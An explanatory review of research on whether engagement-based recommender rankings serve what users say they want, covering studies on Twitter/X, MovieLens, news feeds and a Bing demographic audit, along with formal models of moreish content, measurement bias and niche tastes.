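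Several features of the study limit how far it generalises. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey), and more of them were Democrats. They judged tweets one by one in a long questionnaire rather than while scrolling through a feed. The results describe Twitter's algorithm in early 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking.

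### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers then built a hypothetical alternative timeline for each user. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and selected the user's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

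Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship and hostility, but it could also strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new timeline showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The engagement timeline had countered echo chambers to some extent, since 16% of its political tweets came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline, according to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues.

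The evidence for an echo chamber is limited, however. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement timelines in how readers felt about either political side afterwards. They also tested a version of the stated-preference timeline that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. It contained far less hostility and avoided the increase in tweets from the user's own side. Users rated tweets on a three-point scale, which produced many ties, so this version could satisfy their stated preferences equally well. Earlier audits of Facebook that defined groups by race or religion found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the user's own group, so the increase in own-side content may be specific to politics.

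The small pool of tweets is a more basic limit. The researchers describe it as about twenty per user, but on average 2.35 tweets appeared in both timelines, which leaves fewer than eighteen different ones. A timeline of ten therefore had to include more than half of the pool, and about half of the pool came from the engagement ranker. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if the pool had contained any. X chooses from well over a thousand candidates, so the same rule could have larger effects there, for better or worse.

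The exercise also used each person's real answers. A platform almost never has these and would have to predict them. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a paper on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, argues that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does. That advantage shrinks if the platform has to predict most of the answers.

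### Likes, reposts and replies

Some actions are closer to stated preferences than others. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) details the Stanford study of 715 American users of X, conducted in September and October 2024. The study described each participant's values using a standard list of 19, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model identified which of these values each post expressed.

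For each user, the researchers compared the ranking of their stated values with the ranking of values in different sets of posts. Posts by the accounts that people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their values. The values that the For You algorithm tended to promote had an average correlation of −0.15, which means that they tended to run opposite to the user's own ranking. Users had chosen accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to favour the posts that matched less well.

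Likes and reposts do not explain this, because both fitted users' values fairly well:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies had almost no relationship with users' values, probably because people often reply to argue. An algorithm that weights replies 27 times as heavily as likes, as X's did in 2023, will promote posts that provoke people, even if most of their other actions reflect what they care about. Epstein and colleagues propose this explanation but say it still needs a causal test.

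The study has little data on replies. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and 6.8% were replies, which suggests only about 65. X has since reduced the weight of replies. People may also want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to read about a plan to drain a wetland. The study therefore supports the claim that likes, reposts and replies differ in meaning more strongly than the claim that users dislike what X shows them.

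### News that people engage with and news they endorse

A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), examined news quality. Young Americans spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, interacting with them as they normally would. The feed mixed high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, with low-quality ones, such as conspiracy and highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

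Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more often. The final sample had only 20 people, aged 19 to 24. The researchers wanted to interview people who showed a gap between coins and engagement, so they excluded four who showed none. The averages therefore can't show how common the gap is among young adults.

Including the people who later dropped out does not solve the problem. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 met the researchers' definition of a gap: they engaged with a low-quality post in the mock feed and then gave that type of content at most one coin. This definition is easy to meet. An even split of ten coins over eight posts is 1.25 coins each, so somebody with no strong views could meet it with one tap.

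In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources nearer the top and mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did.

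Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between that last result and the echo chamber in the Twitter experiment. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves. Kim and colleagues gave participants a deliberately balanced set of posts and asked them to design a feed for somebody else, which invites answers about what a feed ought to contain. People may sincerely believe that everyone should read both sides and still not want to see a particular tweet from the other side. A platform that wants to follow stated preferences has to decide which of these questions to ask.

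Four of the 20 participants produced feeds that closely resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, putting engagement ahead of quality because they were thinking, as a company would, about keeping people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

### Training on ratings or on actions

In all of these comparisons, users answered questions about the output of a ranker trained mostly on behaviour. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) report a 2017 field experiment on MovieLens that instead changed what the ranker learned from. The field had moved from ratings to behaviour long before then. Netflix had once offered a prize for better predictions of star ratings, but two of its engineers later argued that ranking by predicted ratings alone could leave out films that members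 wanted to watch but would not rate highly.

The experiment randomly assigned 1,508 users to one of six recommenders. Two of these used the same basic method, matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and film and predicts from how well the two lists match. One learned to predict star ratings, while the other learned to predict whether the user would take a positive action (opening a film's page, adding the film to a wishlist or giving it at least four stars). The second recommender also learned partly from ratings, so the comparison did not fully separate explicit from implicit feedback.

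| Outcome over one month | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Further pages of films viewed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Further pages with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction with recommendations | 2.89 | 3.03 |

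Training on actions roughly doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page, but negative actions (clicks on "not interested" and ratings of 3.5 stars or less) rose even faster. A rating of 3.5 is weak evidence of dislike, so some of the increase may reflect people rating more films. Users of the action-trained recommender also looked through many more pages. Across the experiment, people who viewed more of these pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they had trouble finding anything to watch.

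Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two recommenders, though it was slightly higher for the one trained on actions. About 60 answers for each recommender were too few to reliably detect a difference of a third of a point. The experiment shows that engagement can rise without a matching rise in satisfaction, but not that ratings are better training data than actions.

A recommender that combined the two predictions was a useful compromise, keeping most of the increase in positive actions without significantly increasing the number of further pages people viewed. Negative actions stayed high, and average satisfaction was 3.00.

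A later MovieLens survey shows that behavioural data are not the only source of divergence. In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Wu and colleagues tested four deep-learning recommenders known for high accuracy on a standard set of MovieLens ratings. In 2023 they emailed lists of recommended films to active users and received 445 replies (14%). Each person judged lists from three of these models and from one of two older methods.

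An older method, a form of matrix factorisation, had the highest average satisfaction, 3.50 out of 5. One deep-learning model scored 3.46, and the other three scored between 3.12 and 3.14. The second older method scored 3.16, so older methods were not better in general. All six had learned from users' ratings, so clicks or watch time cannot explain the differences. A model can do well on a benchmark and still produce lists people find less satisfying. Sun and colleagues used settings tuned for the benchmark instead of the new data, which may have lowered the deep-learning models' scores.

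### Where the divergence is largest

The clearest evidence of a large gap between behaviour and stated preferences concerns politics. In the Twitter experiment, the engagement ranker did worse than date order only on political tweets. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had also found that engagement and quality conflicted most for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop had special ranking rules for political and health posts.

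Much of the platforms' evidence is about the quality of posts rather than users' satisfaction with them, and the two can differ. For example, a user who shares a false health claim may be delighted with it. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with very high reach were more often "bad" and less often "good" than average. But these answers are judgements about society, not about whether the user was glad to have seen the post. For health content in particular, the public evidence does not establish that people regret what they engage with.

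Sorting posts by date is not a reliable fix either. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal rankers combined predicted engagement with measures of quality, and the chronological feeds lost some of the protection this gave against such posts.

The evidence on shopping and short videos comes mostly from people's memories. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers. After looking at a recommendation at length and finding that it did not interest them, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated, annoyed or as if they had wasted time. 90% agreed that clicking on a product without doing anything further implies a lack of real interest. The questions described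 the bad experience and asked for a yes or no, which may have encouraged people to agree. The answers show that many people recognise this experience, but the survey did not measure how often a click or a view leads to it.

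## Why people engage with things they do not value

The usual justification for ranking by behaviour is that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than anything they say. This idea comes from economics, where the wants inferred from choices are called revealed preferences. Typical examples, from Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, are people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger, and people who say they want independent bookshops but buy their books online.

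Applied to recommenders, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose what they value.
2. The system records their choices accurately.
3. Past choices predict what people will value in future.
4. So ranking items by predicted choices ranks them by their value to the user.

All three premises are often roughly true. For example, someone who has finished forty cookery videos probably likes cookery. But the conclusion depends on all three, and any one can be false while the other two are true.

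### Do people choose what they value?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed, based on the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host assumes the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

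The model treats the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there. Four numbers determine what happens:

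- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

A session has two parts. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. Then the reflective self has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but the user stays for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. In total:

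items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app and both totals are zero.

#### Crisps and salad

As an invented example, suppose an item is worth 2 to a user and spending the same time elsewhere is worth 1. The platform starts with a feed that has no moreish content, then tries two changes.

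| Feed | q | p | Items the user wanted | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Crisps: more moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Salad: interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight. A platform that judged them by session length would call them equally successful, although one cuts the user's benefit by more than half and the other raises it by 60%.

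As the platform makes the crisps feed more moreish, engagement rises at first. At p = 0.83, the user watches almost ten items and gains a benefit of about 0.1. Once p passes 5/6 (about 0.833), the benefit turns negative, so the user stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness can also come with value. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, and q stays at 0.8. The benefit then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, falls back to 5 at p = 0.75 and reaches zero near p = 0.9. Session length increases throughout, so it is a good guide to the user's benefit only up to p = 0.5.

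#### When maximising engagement goes wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed differs from the best one for the user, then the most engaging feed is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both.

Even a user who never acts on impulse can engage more with content that benefits them less. Suppose a viewer wants bicycle lessons and values their time at 1 per video. A clear set of lessons is worth 4 per video and the viewer needs two videos on average, so the net benefit is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. A padded course is worth 1.5 per video and the viewer needs ten on average, so the net benefit is 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 5. The padded course is worse for the viewer but produces five times the engagement.

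Maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value. Suppose p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀. Then the user loses at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best possible feed, where T is the average session length on that best feed. If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and T is 5, the loss is at most 0.61, when the best feed is worth about 5. An engagement ranker could therefore work well for a library of similar lectures and badly for a feed that mixes lectures with gossip.

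Users' freedom to leave is a limited defence of ranking by behaviour, because it guarantees only that their benefit is above zero. In the model, the reflective self opens the app only if it expects to gain, so users keep returning to the crisps feed for a benefit of 2, even though the original feed gave them 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues agree that it would help platforms to count visits as well as session length. A more moreish feed drives away people with better things to do, while those who remain stay longer, so longer sessions combined with fewer visits are a warning sign. Visit counts can also mislead, because a user who opens a clip that a friend shared through another app may start watching without having decided to visit the platform.

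The model shows what could happen, but the paper does not estimate p, q or v for any real feed. The model also assumes that users accurately predict how much they will gain from a visit, and that watching does not form new habits.

### The inversion problem

More data on session length would not distinguish the crisps feed from the salad feed, because both average eight items. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that this difficulty arises almost everywhere that algorithms learn from human behaviour. The designer wants to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only actions. Somebody has to infer the mental state from the actions, a step the paper calls inversion.

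Inferring people's mental states from their behaviour has been compared to using sonar. A submarine's commander can't turn an echo's return time into a distance without some physics, such as how temperature and salt content affect the speed of sound in water. Interpreting behaviour similarly requires a theory of how mental states produce actions, but this is easy to overlook because the meaning of a click seems obvious.

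The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It never runs out of milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and so used to buy only small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger and larger ones. Its forecasts of what the owner will eat are excellent, but restocking based on them makes the owner worse off.

The same problem affects software that learns from experts. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns what they said about each X-ray, including what they said when tired. Some studies suggest that radiologists' errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift.

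Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues propose two ways to find out what users want. The first is to compare actions that take different amounts of thought. People often click automatically, but reading an article to the end is more likely to be deliberate. If a type of content gets many clicks but few full reads, its clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. The second is to ask a small sample of users what they wanted, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. In the crisps and salad example, asking people how many items they had wanted to watch would distinguish the two feeds, because the answers would average five for one and eight for the other.

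Platforms may combine many signals, including some of displeasure, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that balancing several goals is a different task from finding out what users want. A navigation app can trade journey time against fuel because it can measure both. If none of a ranker's signals measures what users want, the platform cannot know which weights are right.

Inversion has its own risk, however, because somebody must decide which actions reflect a person's real wants. If their theory is mistaken, the system would override choices that people were happy with. Automatic behaviour isn't always a mistake, since habits usually serve people well. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also concede that psychology mostly lacks the precise mathematical models that inversion requires. For example, psychologists can often predict that hurried people will rely more on stereotypes, but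 not by how much. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that automatic choice may be one source of the bias between social groups that audits have found on Facebook.

### Does the system record choices accurately?

A click shows only that the user preferred an item to the others they noticed, and people tend to notice whatever is near the top. Eye-tracking studies of search engine users found that people often stop looking early, so results near the top attract clicks even when lower ones are better.

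The simplest way to describe this is

chance of a click = chance of looking × chance of clicking after looking

Suppose 90% of users look at the video in first place and 10% of those click on it, while 30% look at the video in fifth place and 20% of those click. The recorded click rates are 9% and 6%, so the first video ranks higher even though users who look at the fifth are twice as likely to click on it. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked at the video corrects for this. A platform can estimate that share by showing the same items in different positions at random and comparing the clicks.

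Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues count this correction as a successful case of inversion, because it improved search rankings without complete knowledge of what searchers were thinking. But it can't help an item that nobody has seen, because that item has no clicks to correct. The only way to learn about such an item directly is to show it to somebody. The MusicLab experiment showed how much this early exposure matters.

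#### Video length

Watch time has a different fault, because a single play can't last longer than the video. A viewer who loves a fifteen-second joke can watch for at most fifteen seconds per play. A viewer who gives up on a dull three-minute lecture after forty seconds has watched for longer. A ranker trained on seconds watched would place the lecture higher.

A common way to correct for video length is to compare each view's watch time with that of other views of similarly long videos. If most people watch three-minute videos for a minute, a forty-second view is a poor result. Research on removing bias from watch-time predictions goes back to at least 2022, and recent examples include *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) and *DADF* (2026).

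Comparing videos only with others of similar length assumes that long and short videos are equally worthwhile on average. If a platform's long videos are better, the correction hides that difference. It also can't distinguish between two people who both finish a short joke video when one of them would gladly have watched five more minutes.

Better measurement can mostly correct for the effects of an item's position and length on engagement. But even a perfectly corrected click rate only measures how often people click. Ranking by it would put crisps above salad if people clicked on crisps more, even if they valued the salad more.

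#### Why noise can hurt a minority

The errors that remain may harm some users more than others. Suppose 80% of users prefer popular items and 20% prefer niche ones, and the platform has a signal of each person's taste that is right 75% of the time for both groups. The signal marks 35% of all users as niche, made up of 15% who prefer niche items and 20% who prefer popular ones. Because most users marked as niche actually prefer popular items, a platform that only wants to please as many people as possible will ignore the signal and show everyone popular items. The minority will then get nothing it prefers.

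In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) studies the general form of this problem. If errors in measuring preferences follow a bell curve of the same width for the majority and the minority, niche items make up a smaller share of recommendations than the minority's share of users. Over a wide range, the niche share shrinks further as the errors grow.

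The first result does not hold for all symmetric errors, although Haupt states that it does. If the signal in the example is right 90% of the time for both groups, the platform should follow it. It will then show niche items to 26% of users, more than the 20% who prefer them. When the signal is more accurate for one group than the other, Haupt shows that the share of niche recommendations can range from zero to twice the minority's share of users. Noise therefore does not always favour the majority, but a weak signal can leave the minority with no niche recommendations even when the platform has good intentions.

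### Do past choices predict future value?

Even a complete and accurate user history would cover only the items the system had offered, and it would show what the user picked but not how much they valued it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a model in which these two gaps cause a system that ranks by engagement to fail people with unusual tastes.

On each visit, the platform shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth a fixed amount to everyone, here 1. Niche items are worth a lot to a small group of fans and −1 to everyone else, so that their average value is zero. If 10% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 9 to them. Picking neither item is worth zero on average. Each option's value also varies randomly from visit to visit, and the user picks the option with the highest value on that visit.

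Engagement means picking either item. If the average values of the two items to a user are a and b, then

chance of engagement = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

average utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

With 10% fans, the formulas give these results for a single visit:

| Items shown | User | Chance of engagement | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Fan | Almost 100% | 9.00 |
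| One popular, one niche | Non-fan | 76% | 1.41 |
| One popular, one niche | Average of all users | 78% | 2.17 |

Showing a niche item raises a fan's utility almost fivefold, but it can raise the fan's chance of engaging only from 84% to 100%. The other 90% of users become slightly less likely to engage with anything. Average utility therefore rises while average engagement falls.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by always showing everyone two popular items. The platform then cannot identify the fans, because their histories contain only popular items, which seems to confirm that they want popular items.

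#### The cost of looking for the fans

The paper's alternative is to first show every user one item of each type. The platform continues as long as the user's choices leave the probability that they are a fan of niche items no lower than it was at the start, then switches to popular items. Most non-fans are identified quickly. When fans are very rare, about 91% of non-fans pass over the niche item on their first visit and see only popular items from then on.

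The loss depends on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. In the table, this weight is the importance of each visit relative to the one before, and fans are extremely rare.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The large gains in utility partly reflect how the model defines niche items. A niche item's average value across users is always zero, so the fewer fans it has, the more it must be worth to each of them. If one user in a thousand is a fan, the item is worth 999 to that person. Real niche items may not be worth that much. The researchers also ran simulations with other distributions of value, in which the platform did not know the values in advance. When few users valued niche items and the platform was patient, showing a mix at first still raised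 utility considerably with little loss of engagement.

The better policy also learns only from choices, without asking anyone for a rating, so the model is an argument against always showing what is most popular on average, not against using behaviour as evidence. The model also leaves out that real recommenders can guess that somebody might like a niche film because similar users did.

Real tastes are also less sharply divided. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019) sorted the users in a MovieLens dataset by the share of popular films in their profiles. Less popular films made up more than half of each profile in the fifth of users with the smallest share, while popular films made up more than 85% on average in the fifth with the largest. The users with the smallest share also had the longest profiles, so a recommender had more evidence about their tastes than about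 any other group's.

Even with a long history of a user's choices, a recommender can underestimate how much they would enjoy something new. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note that people tend to explore too little and return to what they know. Some recommenders try to match the variety of their suggestions to that of a user's past choices, but this won't solve the problem if those choices were too narrow.

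### Do stated preferences deserve more authority?

If behaviour is easy to misread, a platform could give more weight to what people say. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, makes the philosophical case for this using Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. An addict, for example, may want the drug and also want not to want it. Brown argues that being true to oneself involves acting on the desires one endorses on reflection, and that recommenders frustrate these desires when they rely on uninformative behaviour.

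Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply a similar idea to films. A film is a guilty pleasure when someone enjoys it but wishes they didn't. Finishing the film looks the same in the data whether or not the viewer feels this way, so the platform has to ask viewers to find out.

This shows that people have information their behaviour may not reveal, but not that they report it accurately. The two-selves model does not settle the matter either, because it is only an assumption of the model that the reflective self's wants are the real ones. Critics of stated preferences have three main worries.

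#### Answers meant to look good

People may say they want serious news because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Kim and colleagues had participants design feeds for fictional users, partly to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, but the answers then no longer described what the participants themselves wanted.

Researchers can also hide where each item came from, as they did in the Twitter experiment by mixing the two timelines. This removes prejudice against the algorithm, but it does not stop people from denying that they enjoy a type of content that embarrasses them.

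#### Poor self-knowledge

People may also not know what they want. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning social media feeds with users' reflections, notes that people find it hard to describe their preferences accurately, and that concrete examples can help. Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. Brown describes a lawyer who realises she would rather be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

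Brown does not think this makes such a preference worthless, since people form their desires partly by reflecting and by listening to others. It is still a problem for surveys, because a differently worded question might have produced a different preference. Asking about a specific item after the user has seen it avoids part of this problem, because the user no longer has to predict a reaction or sum up their general tastes.

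#### Aspirational answers

The third worry is that people will describe the person they would like to be, then dislike the content that person would read. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train two sets of models, one for each kind of preference.

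In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten articles, chosen by the "actual" models, by the "ideal" models or at random. They could accept the recommended article or take a random one instead. Everyone then read and rated the recommended article, whatever they had decided, so the ratings include those of people who would have skipped it.

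The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models disagreed. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

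The aspirations reflected what people valued. People who received "ideal" articles enjoyed them less but felt better off after reading them, and they were willing to pay about 19% more for the service. The results also give some support to ranking by behaviour. People were more likely to choose the articles they enjoyed more, and both kinds of recommendation beat random ones on every measure.

The "actual" models were trained on what people said they actually wanted, not on recorded clicks. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of stated preference. It shows that many people can describe the conflict between them when surveyed about both, but it is weaker evidence about how a ranker trained on clicks would perform.

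Asking people after they read whether they are better off does not remove every bias. The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Readers may say the finance tips left them better off because that seems the proper answer. Khambatta and colleagues collected these ratings straight after reading, so the ratings can't show whether anybody later managed their money better.

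The ratings also conflict, since the articles that people enjoyed more left them feeling less well off. The "actual" models did better if satisfaction means enjoyment, and the "ideal" models did better if it means feeling better off. Philosophers dispute whether satisfying preferences can justify recommendations at all. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation, meaning a consistent account of what makes a recommendation good for the user.

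## Differences between groups of users

The gap between what people do and what they value may also be wider for some groups than for others. When researchers find that a recommender serves women or older people worse, they may mean any of three things:

- The system predicts one group's behaviour less accurately (an accuracy gap).
- One group is less satisfied with what it receives (a satisfaction gap).
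- The same behaviour goes with different levels of satisfaction in different groups (a difference in meaning).

A recommender system can predict two groups' clicks equally well and still leave one group less satisfied. Researchers often conflate predictive accuracy with satisfaction. For example, Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, says that fairness to users typically concerns how effective the recommendations are for each user, and links this to making sure that all users are equally satisfied.

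The gap between relevance scores and users' ratings depends most on whether the same behavior is equally good evidence of satisfaction in each group. If a completed view is weaker evidence of satisfaction among older users than among younger ones, a ranker that treats all completed views alike will score items too high for older users.

### Two music services

Imagine two music services whose older listeners are equally dissatisfied, for different reasons. The numbers are invented.

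| | Service A, under 50 | Service A, over 50 | Service B, under 50 | Service B, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts of whether a listener will finish a song | 85% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| Songs played to the end | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Satisfied with songs they finished | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Satisfied with songs they skipped | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Satisfied with songs overall** | **65%** | **50%** | **65%** | **50%** |

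Service A has few listeners over 50 and little data on their tastes. Its relevance scores are less accurate for these listeners than for younger ones, and the older listeners are less satisfied. A finished song is equally good evidence of satisfaction in both groups, so more data on what older people play would probably help.

On service B, older listeners often leave the phone in another room and let songs they dislike play on. Their behaviour looks the same as that of younger listeners, so the platform does not detect the problem. It would have to ask people what they thought of the songs, because more listening data would not reveal the dislike.

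### The 2017 audit of Bing

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined whether satisfaction with Bing differed by age and gender. The data covered two weeks in February 2016 and included 32 million views of results pages by 4 million desktop and laptop users in the United States.

Users stated their age and gender when they registered. The researchers also predicted both from each person's searches, and excluded anyone whose prediction did not match their stated details. This removed false answers, but it probably also removed people whose searches were unusual for their age or gender, and a search engine might serve those people worst. Of the remaining users, 86% were aged 35 to 74 and fewer than 1% were under 18.

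The audit used four behavioural measures of satisfaction:

- graded utility, an estimate from −1 to 1 that takes into account the outcome of the search and the effort it took
- reformulation rate, the share of queries that the user followed with a reworded version, which usually means the results were poor
- page click count, the number of clicks on the results page
- successful click count, the number of clicked results on which the user stayed for more than 30 seconds.

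Older users did better on all four measures. After the researchers rescaled each measure to between 0 and 1, the youngest group scored 0 for successful clicks and the oldest scored 0.31. Men and women did not visibly differ.

#### Why the raw averages mislead

Among older users, 30% made navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users. Rare queries, which are harder to answer, were more common among younger users (39% versus 30%).

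Suppose a search engine satisfies people of every age on 90% of navigational queries and 60% of all others. If navigational queries make up 30% of older users' searches and 13% of younger users', the overall satisfaction rate will be 69% for older users and 64% for younger users. The five-point gap comes entirely from the mix of queries, because the engine performs equally well for both groups on each type.

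The equal averages for men and women could also hide a small gap in men's favour. Men made slightly more rare queries and slightly fewer navigational ones than women, so they should have had somewhat worse results.

The researchers tried three ways of making the comparison fairer.

| Method | What it holds constant | Difference by age | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Query, top results and the result the user settled on | Much smaller than in the raw data | None visible |
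| Multilevel model | Topic and difficulty of the query | Older users slightly better, especially on hard queries | Very little |
| Pairwise comparison | Query | Older users slightly better | Very little |

#### Matching

To match searches, the researchers kept only navigational queries that each group had made at least ten times. For each query, they found the result that most often received the successful click that ended a search. They then kept only the searches that ended with a successful click on that result and showed the same results in the first eight places. This left 1.2 million page views, about 4% of the original data.

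Mehrotra and colleagues reason that if Bing were systematically underserving younger users, the age trend would have remained after matching. That is reasonable for the kinds of search they kept, but each of those searches had ended in a successful click on the usual result, so the matching removed most of the failures. If younger users more often gave up without finding what they wanted, the matched data would not show it.

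#### The multilevel model

The second method uses all types of query. It assumes that

expected value of the measure = f⁻¹(α + β × difficulty)

where f is a function suited to the type of measure, such as a logarithm for counts of clicks. Each combination of age group, gender and topic has its own α, which sets the general level, and its own β, which sets how fast the measure changes as queries get harder. The model builds each α and β from separate effects for age, gender and topic, plus an adjustment for the combination. It pulls all of these effects towards zero unless the data support them, so a combination with few searches does not produce an extreme estimate.

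A query could look easy just because the people who make it tend to click a lot. To account for this, the researchers measured difficulty by ranking the queries within each demographic group by graded utility and averaging each query's positions across the groups. They then fitted the model to a random sample of 1.4 million page views.

The model does not control for what the user wanted. Mehrotra and colleagues note that someone in their twenties and someone in their sixties may need different pages about retirement planning. A search engine that mostly answers the younger person's question could do badly for the older one, even though the topic and difficulty are the same.

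#### Comparing pairs of searches

The third method estimates differences in satisfaction directly. It compares two searches for the same query by people from different groups to infer which person was more satisfied. It compares reformulation first. If that doesn't distinguish them, it selects the person whose graded utility is more than 0.4 higher or, failing that, the person with at least three more successful clicks. It also accepts smaller differences if both measures favour the same person. It leaves all other pairs undecided.

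The researchers set these thresholds at 2.5 times the largest effect they thought demographic habits could have on each measure. For every pair of age groups, the estimated chance that a user from the older group was more satisfied than one from the younger group was close to 50%.

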